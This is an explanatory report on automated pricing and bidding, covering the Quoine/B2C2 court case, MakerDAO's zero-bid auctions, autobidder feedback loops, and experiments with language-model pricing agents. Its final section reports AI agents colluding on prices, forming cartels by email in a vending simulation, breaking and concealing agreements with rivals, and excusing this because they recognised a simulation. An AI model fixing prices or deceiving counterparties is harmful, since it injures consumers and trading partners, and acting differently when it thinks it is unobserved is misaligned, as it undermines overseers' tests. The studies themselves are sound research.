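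The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of that mistake. This clearly did not describe Boonen. The majority also doubted that Pulsar and Tomita had made the right kind of mistake, because they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, not misunderstood a term of the contract.

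B2C2 lost on another point when the appeal judges reversed Thorley's ruling that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. Thorley had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much since 2017 that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. This left B2C2 with a claim for damages, which the court would assess separately.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the cancellation stand. He thought a court should ask what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and that Boonen's email showed the answer. Under the majority's approach, Quoine would have had to show that Boonen knew in advance that every possible sale at 10 bitcoin would be an error, which he could hardly have foreseen. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. The majority replied that both sides had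 chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and that a court should not give them one afterwards.

Mance's rule seems fairer in a case this extreme, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. It would be harder to apply to a sale at two or three times the market price, which might result from an error or from ordinary volatility. The majority's rule is more predictable, and it gives exchanges a strong reason to write their own cancellation rules, as Quoine did in September 2017. Awkwardly, though, it may leave a programmer who never thinks about when a fallback price might apply in a safer legal position than one who considers the question carefully.

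Both judgments concern deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Thorley expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### How MakerDAO's keepers normally compete

MakerDAO's lending system runs as software on Ethereum. A borrower locks ether in a "vault" and receives Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The ether must be worth considerably more than the loan. If its price falls too far, anyone may trigger an auction of the vault's ether. Bots called keepers trigger these auctions and bid in them.

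At the time, the auction had two stages. Keepers first raised their bids in Dai until one of them covered the debt plus a penalty. Then, as *Unveiling the Mechanisms of DAI* (2024) explains, they competed to accept less and less ether for that sum, and the borrower got back whatever was left. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) gives the bids from the second stage of a very small auction on June 17, 2020, each from a different keeper:

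| Time | Ether accepted for 26.205 Dai | Discount to market price |
|---|---|---|
| 17:55 | 0.126 | 9.3% |
| 17:56 | 0.122 | 6.3% |
| 17:56 | 0.118 | 3.2% |
| 17:57 | 0.115 | 0.6% |

In two minutes, four bots brought the price to within 1 percent of the market price. Each bot only needed to beat the previous bid and still make a profit, and none had a rule specifying what ether was worth.

Most auctions had fewer bids than this one. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) examined 6,762 MakerDAO auctions and found an average of 2.63 bids per auction. So even on ordinary days, a fair price often depended on one or two competitors.

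### Zero bids on March 12, 2020

On March 12, 2020, the price of ether fell by more than 40 percent in the market panic at the start of the pandemic. Thousands of vaults no longer held enough ether, and keepers triggered almost 4,000 auctions. At the same time, so many people were trying to trade that Ethereum's fees jumped.

Many keepers missed the auctions because the fees they offered were too low to get their bids into a block, and *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* reports that some bots malfunctioned under the steep fall in price. According to *StableSims* (2022), a keeper also needed enough Dai to pay for its bid and had to leave it locked up during the auction. A keeper with enough Dai for a normal day could therefore take part in only a few of the thousands of auctions. Bidding had also become riskier because the ether might be worth much less by the time the keeper received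 it.

The few keepers still bidding discovered that they could win with bids of zero. ForkLog describes keepers winning up to 50 ether at once for a fraction of one Dai. They still had to pay Ethereum's high fees, but those were tiny compared with the value of the ether.

MakerDAO had made this easier by shortening the minimum duration of a bid from three days to ten minutes, according to Cryptonewz (2020). Ten minutes is about 40 Ethereum blocks, normally plenty of time for a rival to respond, but on March 12 a rival's transaction could wait longer than that and arrive after the auction ended.

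In the most detailed count, reported by Cryptonewz, a research team called Whiterabbit found that 1,462 of 3,994 auctions (36.6 percent) ended with a winning bid of zero. The ether sold in those auctions was worth $8.325 million. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* also puts the loss at more than $8 million.

That comes to about $5,700 per auction, roughly the value of 50 ether at that day's low prices, so the zero bidders seem to have won mostly large lots. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* values all the auctions that day at about $10.4 million. If the two figures are comparable, keepers paid nothing for about 80 percent of the ether, measured by value.

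### Who paid for the free ether

Borrowers and MakerDAO shared the loss. Suppose a vault holds $150 worth of ether, and its owner owes 110 Dai including the penalty. In a competitive auction, a keeper might pay 110 Dai for $112 worth of ether, and the borrower would get back the remaining $38 worth. If a keeper instead wins with a bid of zero, it takes all the ether, the borrower loses that $38, and MakerDAO never collects the 110 Dai.

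The reported totals fit this pattern. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) gives a Dai shortfall of $6 million and an estimate that vault owners received up to $2.5 million less ether than they should have. Together they total up to $8.5 million, close to Whiterabbit's figure. The Block puts MakerDAO's remaining bad debt at around $4 million, presumably because its reserves absorbed some of the shortfall.

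The losses were very uneven. The owner of the largest vault lost 35,000 ether, according to Cryptonewz, and some borrowers said they had lost their life savings. In September 2020 MakerDAO decided not to compensate them.

The Defiant's *Ether Plunge Tests DeFi Giant While Ripple Effects Have Just Begun* (2020) reported the next day that MakerDAO had considered an emergency shutdown but decided against it. To cover the bad debt, MakerDAO created new MKR, the token whose holders govern the system, and auctioned it for Dai. According to The Block's *The Maker Foundation appears to be winning MKR auctions* (2020), the Maker Foundation, the nonprofit that supported MakerDAO, appeared to have won all of the first 33 auctions. The foundation said it had only given some bidders technical help. The auctions eventually raised more than 5 million Dai, and the investment firm Paradigm reportedly bought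 68 percent of the MKR, according to Crowdfund Insider.

### How MakerDAO changed its auctions

MakerDAO changed its auction settings soon after the crash, and the auction lengths recorded in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* reflect the change. A longer auction gives a delayed bid more time to arrive, but it also locks up the bidder's Dai for longer and exposes the bidder to further falls in price, so it may discourage some of the competitors it is meant to help.

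MakerDAO also gave its governors the power to suspend auctions immediately. Crowdfund Insider describes a further proposal to restart any auction with fewer than three bids and two different bidders. This would have caught a lone keeper bidding zero, but one owner running two bots could get around it. The rule would also have restarted many ordinary auctions, since the average was 2.63 bids.

A later redesign, Liquidations 2.0, dealt with the problem more directly. As *StableSims* describes it, the auction opens at a price based on MakerDAO's price feed, and the price falls from there. Under set conditions a keeper has to restart the auction, which keeps the price from dropping too far. A keeper can also pay with a flash loan, which it takes out and repays within a single transaction, so it no longer needs its own stock of Dai. The lower cost of entry should attract more bidders. A lone keeper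 can still wait for a lower price, but not until it reaches zero.

This design depends on the price feed, which was late on March 12 because its updates went through the same congested network. In a falling market, an outdated price is too high. An auction that starts too high may find no buyer for a while, leaving the debt uncovered as ether loses value. The resulting loss is usually smaller than the loss from giving the ether away.

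### Why the other bots left together

Feedback between bots explains even less of the zero bids than of Quoine's trades. A zero bid isn't a response to a rival's bid, and these bids won because no rival bid against them. Feedback may have helped drive keepers away, though, because the auctions created more transactions, which raised fees and priced out more keepers. It is unclear how much of the rise in fees came from keepers and how much from everyone else trying to trade.

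In an auction with rising bids, the winner pays roughly the most that the second-highest bidder was willing to pay. With only one bidder, the price falls to the minimum the rules allow, which at MakerDAO was zero. At Quoine, a forced buyer paid whatever the cheapest remaining seller asked. Both markets relied only on competition to keep prices reasonable.

Such a market can look safe for a long time. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that MakerDAO's auctions worked well most of the time but ran into trouble under stress. If ten keepers watch every auction and each is unavailable a fifth of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that at most one is available is about 1 in 240,000. If a jump in fees gives each keeper a 90 percent chance of dropping out, that chance rises to 74 percent.

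The number of bots is therefore a poor measure of a market's safety if they all depend on the same network, need the same currency and face the same falling price. Those conditions are also most likely to fail when many borrowers are in trouble and the most property is up for sale. Quoine's market was even weaker, because a single program supplied nearly all the offers and one forgotten password change stopped it.

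A price limit can protect a market without competitors, but only if its source of prices still works when they are gone. Thorley's list of missing precautions included a price range for forced trades. If Quoine had taken that range from the outside prices its Quoter Program collected, the range would have disappeared along with the offers. The software would also have needed an instruction to stop trading when it had no current price, whereas B2C2's software was designed to keep quoting in that situation.

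## Automated bidders in today's ad auctions

Advertisers at Overture had to decide the most they would pay for a click. Today advertisers can leave that decision to the software too. They set a goal, such as getting the most clicks within a budget or reaching a certain cost per sale, and an autobidder sets the bid in each auction. Google's *Bidding Basics* lists several such strategies, and *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls autobidding the prevalent way to manage campaigns.

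### One multiplier for every bid

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, give the example of an advertiser that will pay $2 per purchase on average. The autobidder predicts how likely each click is to lead to a purchase. If the chance is 5 percent, the click is worth 5 percent of $2, or 10 cents. The autobidder then scales all the advertiser's bids by the same number:

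bid = multiplier × predicted value

*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes this as the standard approach and mentions related systems at Yahoo and Alibaba.

In a second-price auction, the best multiplier is often above 1. Suppose three clicks are worth 10 cents each, and the highest rival bids are 6, 8 and 15 cents. With a multiplier of 1, the advertiser wins two clicks for 14 cents, which is 6 cents less than they are worth. With a multiplier of 1.6, it wins all three, worth 30 cents, for 29 cents. The third click costs more than it is worth, but the average still meets the target.

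The autobidder finds this multiplier by trial and correction:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step × (value won − amount paid)

An autobidder with a budget does much the same, raising the multiplier when spending is behind schedule and lowering it when spending is ahead.

These corrections affect other advertisers, because under second-price rules the runner-up's bid sets the winner's price. If A is the runner-up at 6 cents and its multiplier rises from 1 to 1.5, B pays 9 cents for the click instead of 6. B now has less room under its target, so its autobidder lowers B's multiplier. An increase by one bidder therefore usually leads the other to cut its bids, whereas in the fly book case one seller's increase led the other to raise its price too.

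### Two autobidders settle, but three may not

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two autobidders following this rule always settle if their multipliers stay bounded, though the result can be lopsided. Suppose there are two ad places, the first worth $2 to A and $1 to B, and the second worth $1 to A and $2 to B. If both multipliers start out equal, they settle at 2, and each advertiser gets its preferred place for $2. If A's multiplier starts slightly higher, B pays slightly more than A, so the gap between the multipliers widens until A's is at 2 and B's is at 1. A can then take both places for $3, exactly what they are worth to it, and B gets nothing. Neither advertiser chose this outcome, and the two places now produce $3 of value instead of $4.

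With three autobidders, the bids can cycle forever. In this example each advertiser wants two places:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $1 | |
| B | | $2 | $1 |
| C | $1 | | $2 |

Each advertiser normally wins its $2 place, so A's bid sets B's price, B's sets C's, and C's sets A's. If A's multiplier rises, B pays more and its multiplier falls. C then pays less and its multiplier rises, which makes A pay more, so A's multiplier falls. The correction reaches A only after its multiplier has gone too far. In simulations with values varying around these proportions, the system ended up in the same cycle from three starting points.

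Each link in the ring reverses the direction of the change. With four advertisers in a ring, an increase comes back as a further increase, and the simulated multipliers got stuck, alternating between high and low around the ring. With five, they cycled again. The swings don't grow without limit, because an autobidder that bids too high starts to win overpriced ads and must then lower its multiplier to meet its target.

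Paes Leme and colleagues also showed that autobidders can imitate logic gates, with a high multiplier standing for 1 and a low one for 0. A NOR gate gives 1 only if all its inputs are 0, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. For example, an advertiser can act as a NOR gate if it wants two places. The first is worth $5 to it. The second is worth $2 but costs $4, so winning it takes a multiplier above 2. If all the input bidders have low multipliers, the first place costs only $2. The advertiser can then buy both for $6, less than their combined value of $7, and its multiplier goes high. If any input bidder has a high multiplier, the first place costs $4. Both would then cost $8, more than they are worth, so the advertiser has to give up the second place and its multiplier stays low.

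In one simulation, 21 bidders represented three logic gates, each meant to output 1 only if the other two output 0. The system settled with one gate at 1 and two at 0. In another, three bidders in a ring each had to be the opposite of the next, which no assignment of 0s and 1s can satisfy, and their multipliers never settled. Finding a consistent assignment is known to be hard in general, so there is probably no fast way to tell whether a large set of autobidders has a stable state.

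### Overcorrection and its cost

The proof for two autobidders assumes that multipliers change smoothly. Real software changes them in steps, and Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, showed that large steps can keep even two autobidders from settling. They used a common variant of the rule:

new multiplier = old multiplier × *e*^(*η* × (value won − amount paid))

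The number *η* sets how strongly the autobidder reacts. In the two-place example, if both multipliers start at 1, each advertiser wins a place worth $2 and pays the other's multiplier in dollars. The rule then gives these multipliers:

| Round | *η* = 0.9 | *η* = 1.0986 | *η* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 3.00 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 3.00 | 1.85 |
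| 4 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 1.86 | 1.00 | 3.34 |

The first column approaches 2, the second alternates between 1 and 3, and the third shows no regular pattern. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the example is formally chaotic when *η* is at least about 1.61. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start can grow until it changes the outcome, so nobody can forecast the bids far ahead.

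In this example, the chaos disappears if the software never lets a multiplier go below 1, a sensible rule in a second-price auction. Even with the chaos, the platform's average revenue was the same as when the bids settled. But in another example, with a single autobidder and a range of minimum prices, chaos reduced both revenue and the value of the ads won. Anagnostides and colleagues also constructed a larger market that appears to be chaotic even when multipliers change smoothly.

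Cycling can hurt advertisers too. In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) measured each advertiser's regret, which is how much worse it did than if it had known all its rivals' bids in advance. They proved that, under certain conditions, an autobidder whose multiplier fluctuates a lot must have high regret. They then simulated the ring of three with two common types of bidding software, for advertisers with budgets and for those with return targets. The multipliers cycled in every case, and regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

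Their main, more general result is that no fast algorithm can guarantee every advertiser low regret within its budget or target, unless a class of problems that most experts believe to be hard turns out to be easy. This holds even if the platform coordinates all the autobidders, but it is a worst-case result, and many markets may be easier. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, with one common type of autobidder, advertisers as a group get at least half of the best possible value even if bids never settle.

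None of these three papers documents a cycle in a live auction. Their examples are small and chosen to produce the behavior, and Paes Leme and colleagues assume that the same ad places come up repeatedly and that the software predicts their value perfectly. Real traffic changes constantly, which might break up a cycle or just make it hard to notice. Engineers may run into unstable bidding in practice. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) recommends having a campaign sit out some auctions when its bidding software is "temporarily unstable", but it doesn't attribute the instability to rival autobidders.

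### First-price rules return

In the model, first-price rules stop the cycling. The winner pays its own bid, so an autobidder overspends whenever its multiplier is above 1 and could spend more whenever it is below 1, whatever its rivals do. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that all the multipliers then converge to 1. In one of their simulated markets, basing about 15 percent of the price on the winner's own bid and the rest on the runner-up's was enough to stop the cycling.

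Display advertising, the banners and videos on other companies' websites, also returned to first-price rules, but for a different reason. According to *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021), publishers had noticed that the highest bid was sometimes far above the price they received. Some began to use software that raised their price floor (the minimum bid they would accept) in real time. Advertisers suspected that the software waited for the bids and then set the floor just below the highest one. The winner would then pay nearly its full bid in a supposedly second-price auction. First-price rules at least made it explicit that winners paid what they bid.

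Google's exchange finished switching to first-price auctions on September 25, 2019, except for a small share of traffic kept for comparison, according to Google's notice to buyers, *September 2019* (2019). MarTech's *Google Ad Manager adopting first price auctions for programmatic display, video* reported that the switch did not affect auctions for Google Search or YouTube.

Buyers therefore had a reason to bid less than an ad was worth to them, as at Overture. This is now called bid shading. Overture's advertisers could look up their rivals' bids, but a buyer of display ads doesn't know them in advance. As in *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020), its software estimates the chance of winning at each price and chooses the bid *b* that maximizes

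(value − *b*) × chance of winning at *b*

If an ad is worth $10 and each extra dollar adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, the best bid is $5. It wins half the time and earns $2.50 on average.

Goke and colleagues studied four groups of publishers that switched to first-price rules on the exchange Xandr between 2017 and 2020, and compared them with publishers that had not switched. Prices immediately jumped by 35 to 75 percent. After the last three switches, the increase faded within 30 to 60 days, and faster each time. Goke and colleagues conclude that buyers at first shaded their bids too little and then learned to shade them more.

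### Price floors against bid shading

A publisher can recover some of the money by raising its floor. With a floor of $6 in the last example, the buyer's best bid is $6. The buyer still earns $2.40 on average, so it has little reason to leave, but the publisher's average income from that buyer rises from $2.50 to $3.60. The publisher risks losing bids from other buyers, such as one that values the ad at $5.50.

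The best public evidence comes from Yahoo. Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions*, describe software that puts random price floors on 1 percent of traffic, estimates from a week of data how each buyer responds, and calculates new floors every day. Most buyers did respond. In the third quarter of 2022, the average price on Yahoo's own exchange was 16.57 percent higher under these floors than under floors that staff set by hand, but the exchange sold 13.86 percent fewer ads, so its revenue rose by only 0.41 percent. Yahoo offered the unsold ad space on Google's exchange, which brought the total revenue gain to 1.27 percent.

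Floors depend on past bids and shaded bids depend on the floors, so the two form a loop. So far the loop doesn't seem to run away. The floors that Alcobendas and colleagues show barely moved over two weeks in November 2022. A buyer won't knowingly bid more than an ad is worth to it, so a floor that keeps rising eventually leaves too many ads unsold. Contracts with large buyers also bar Yahoo from using the same day's bids to set floors, which limits the loop to about one round a day.

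A faster loop is possible where such contracts don't apply. In *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions*, Feng, Lahaie and colleagues (2020) propose an algorithm that tries floors slightly above and below the current one on small slices of traffic, then moves in the direction that earns more. They tested it on simulated bidders, partly using bids from Google's exchange, and assumed that how each bidder responds to a floor doesn't change. They acknowledge that real buyers may change their bidding over hours or weeks. The Yahoo test could not measure such long-term reactions either, so there is good evidence of how bids respond to floors but little evidence of what happens after many rounds.

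The information an exchange gives to buyers can also make bids unstable. Suppose two short video ads at $6 each beat one long ad at $8 for the same ad break. If the exchange tells each winner separately that it could have bid $4 less, both cut their bids to $2 and lose. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) gives a worked example in which bids oscillate for this reason, but settle when the feedback takes both discounts into account.

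### Bidding to outrank a named rival

Google once offered a strategy called "target outranking share" that seems well suited to starting a bidding war. An advertiser named a rival's website and the share of auctions in which it wanted to appear above that rival. According to the software company Karooya, the tool adjusted bids daily and let the advertiser set a maximum bid.

Two advertisers can't both outrank each other in the same auction. If each aimed to outrank the other in 60 percent of auctions, at least one would always fall short, and its bids would rise in daily rounds until they reached the maximum, as in the Overture contest.

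There seems to be no public record of two autobidders driving up bids by trying to outrank each other. The available accounts each cover only one side and describe successes. Think with Google's *How Lazada outranked the rest* reports that the shopping site Lazada increased its traffic by more than 30 percent. An advertiser in PPC Hero's *Google Target Outranking Share Bid Strategy Success* paid about $4 more per click, but the article doesn't say whether the rival also used an autobidder. Advertisers don't name a rival in Google's current "target impression share" strategy, but if two of them both want the top place every time, their goals conflict in the same way.

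### What limits an escalation now

A maximum bid is the surest limit, because it applies to every auction. A budget caps the total loss but not the price of a single click. A return target ties bids to what the ads are worth, but it works only on average and after the fact. The fly book's repricers had no such tie to the book's value. In the third column of the table above, each advertiser pays $4.48 for an ad worth $2 in the second round before its autobidder corrects the bid. A target also depends on accurate sales data. If an advertiser's website reports every purchase twice, an autobidder with a target of $2 per purchase will pay up to $4 for each actual purchase.

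The platform has the most control. Yang and colleagues point out that it often supplies the autobidders as well as running the auction. It may also decide how publishers can set floor prices, as Google did with a single system from 2019 until December 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining unified pricing rules*). Unlike the two booksellers, a platform can therefore observe the whole loop. Yang and colleagues suggest that it watch for fluctuating multipliers as a sign that advertisers are doing badly. It could then make the autobidders react less strongly, although a platform that earns more from high bids has less reason to step in if bids get stuck at a high level.

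## Language-model agents as competing sellers

Repricers and autobidders follow formulas, but a language model can set prices without one. The owner states a goal in ordinary words, software sends the model recent prices and sales, and the model replies with a new price and often a short explanation. In principle, such an agent could have stopped the fly book's price increases early by recognizing that no textbook sells for $2 million and that the rival was simply adding 27 percent to every price. Unlike a repricer, it can also email the rival and propose that both charge more.

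### Four sellers that cannot talk

Several recent experiments build on one by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which competing sellers each leave their pricing to a separate GPT-4 agent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which each agent sets a price every period, then learns all the prices and its own sales and profit. The agent doesn't know how demand depends on price, and it can communicate with its rival only through prices. One version of the instructions stressed not undermining profitability, while another mentioned that a lower price can sell more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents soon charged more than the competitive price, by an amount that depended on the wording of the instructions, and that their notes mentioned a fear of price wars.

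Lee's own experiment has four sellers instead of two and uses the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee turned their step-by-step reasoning off or down to its lowest setting and told each agent to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. Every period, each agent received all four prices and its own results for the last 20 periods, plus two notes of up to 40 words that it had written to itself. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 periods per run.

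Each unit costs a seller 1, and prices can go from 0 to 5. A formula that the agents never see gives each seller's sales:

*e*^(4 × (2 − own price)) / (1 + sum of *e*^(4 × (2 − price)) over all four sellers)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. If each seller chose its best price given what the others charged, all four would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 a period. If they acted together as a monopolist, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. But a seller that cut to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so each has a reason to undercut.

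In the table, a profit score of 0 means the competitive profit and 100 means the monopoly profit. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit score | Runs settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15 | 0 |
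| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35 | 1 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2 | 5 |

Most Claude and Gemini markets settled near the monopoly profit without any communication. In half of the DeepSeek markets, sellers undercut each other by 0.01 at a time, like the repricers that sold penny books, but stopped close to the competitive price.

When Lee mixed the models, Gemini tended to pull prices up because it opened and settled at the highest price. It gained less from this than Claude or DeepSeek, because they priced a few hundredths below it and took more of the sales. Amazon's Nessie had an easier task because it looked for rivals that would match its price exactly.

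### High prices that lost money for everyone

Prices stopped changing at 3.00 in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets. By Lee's formula, each seller earned about 0.034 a period, less than half of the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about 0.49 by cutting its price to 2.00, and if the other three had followed, all four would still have earned 0.20. Yet the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes and wrote that no firm had a reason to leave it.

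Every Gemini seller in every run set its own opening price at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. Shops using pricing tools built on the same model could therefore all start with the same mistake, which is closer to a shared fault than to a feedback loop. Each agent then saw three rivals charging the same price, which may have made it look right. The agents' short memory probably made the mistake harder to correct, because once all four prices had stayed the same for 20 periods, an agent had no record of sales at any other price except what it had put in its notes.

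The all-GPT markets failed differently. In those agents' notes, Lee found only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust if the gap became too wide, with no profit calculations. This creates a feedback loop with a gain of about 1, so each small move by one seller can shift the whole market. In 14 of the 20 runs the price drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two it fell below cost.

These were cheap models that did little or no reasoning, and a stronger model might well have done the missing calculation. But a shop that has to reprice thousands of products could plausibly choose cheap models.

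### What the agent can see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied the information that agents received. In their main market, two sellers offer an identical product and the cheaper one gets every sale. One type of agent receives the full record of both sellers' prices and sets a price every period. Another type receives a summary of its own results every 25 periods and returns a list of probabilities. Software then draws each price from that list until the next update. The second type costs less to run because it needs fewer calls to the model.

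Two agents of the first type kept prices well above cost, while two of the second type cut theirs almost to the lowest available. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market where the products differed. Hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history lowered prices most. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, an owner who has never thought about collusion could encourage it just by giving the agent more data.

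In one run, a language-model agent competed against a simple bot that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it by one step after a period without a sale. From the third period on, the language model charged the same price as the bot. Sellers with equal prices split the customers, so the bot made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and the language model matched each increase. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

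The language model's matching was sensible here because the ceiling was also the monopoly price, so every step up earned the pair more. For the same reason, the run doesn't show whether the agent would have stopped at a price that drove customers away. Bichler and colleagues present the run as a single illustration.

Prices cycled in some mixed pairs. An agent that saw the full history would set a high price, and a rival that couldn't see that price would learn from its own sales how much it could charge while staying cheaper. The first agent then sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers, or reset it to the ceiling. The agents made this reset without being programmed to, though repricing companies sell a programmed version of it.

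### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can send messages have a more direct way to raise prices. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, describes a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. They buy stock from simulated suppliers, set their own prices and can email one another.

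An early cartel formed when Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. According to an Inc. newsletter, Opus 4.6 told one rival that it and another rival were "coordinating pricing to avoid a race to the bottom". It proposed charging $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water.

Later Claude models kept forming cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's reasoning about whether a rival's proposal was collusion that someone might report. The model concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted the proposal, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. A few steps later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly."

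Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it considered offering a rival a deal because "penny wars" were squeezing both of them. It thought the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". So the agent had correctly identified a downward price spiral, and its remedy was a cartel. (It still finished last.)

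Some pricing agreements between agents did not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms in July 2026. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

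Breaking a price agreement was tempting because, according to Andon Labs, Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. At $2.15, three sellers who share the customers equally earn 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per customer. At $2.14, Sol could earn 64 cents on nearly every sale, almost three times as much, until the others reacted. According to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it.

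The newest results are quite different. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. None of the three new models colluded. They ended four Arena games with these average balances, compared with six games in which each ran a machine alone:

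| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition left all three with less money, but none went bankrupt from undercutting one another down to one cent. The balances alone don't show how much of the drop came from lower prices and how much from sharing customers.

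It is unclear how readily the models would form cartels when running real shops. Andon Labs notes that the models often identify their situation as a simulation and use this to excuse what they do. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so more to avoid a penalty than because collusion is wrong. A real owner could forbid collusion in the instructions, but that may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues with pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

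### Agents on both sides of a sale

In other experiments, agents act for the buyers too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market from Microsoft Research with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The tasks include ordering food and hiring home-improvement services, and all of the data is invented.

The buyers were poor at comparing offers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that they favored the first proposal they received so strongly that answering quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering better quality. The paper also cites a shopping test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the page 77 percent of the time. If buyers behave like this, a seller risks less by overpricing, provided its offer arrives first or its listing appears near the top.

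In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of their owners. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without anyone approving them first. The employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, it randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants didn't notice, and rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale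 where 4 was perfectly fair.

Prices in Project Deal did not run away. Anthropic described escalation such as competing buyers bidding a lab-grown ruby up from $60 to $65 in one version. Each agent had only $100 and most items were one-offs, which left little room for larger increases. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which suggests that an unsupervised buyer needs to check more than whether the price is reasonable.

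### How reliably agents notice a bad price

None of these experiments seems to have deliberately shown an agent a mispriced item, so the evidence on whether agents notice mispricing is incidental. In one encouraging case, Bichler and colleagues matched a language model with a bot that always undercut the last price, and the model adapted to the bot's predictable cycle and took most of the profit. But another agent kept its price high for about 200 periods while a learning program stayed one or two steps below it. The program earned 71 percent of the profit over the whole 300-period run.

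Opus 4.8 did worse at pricing a can of Coke. In the Arena, it charged well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". Unlike a fixed rule, which would have ignored the lack of sales, Opus 4.8 considered it and still justified keeping the price high. It also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.

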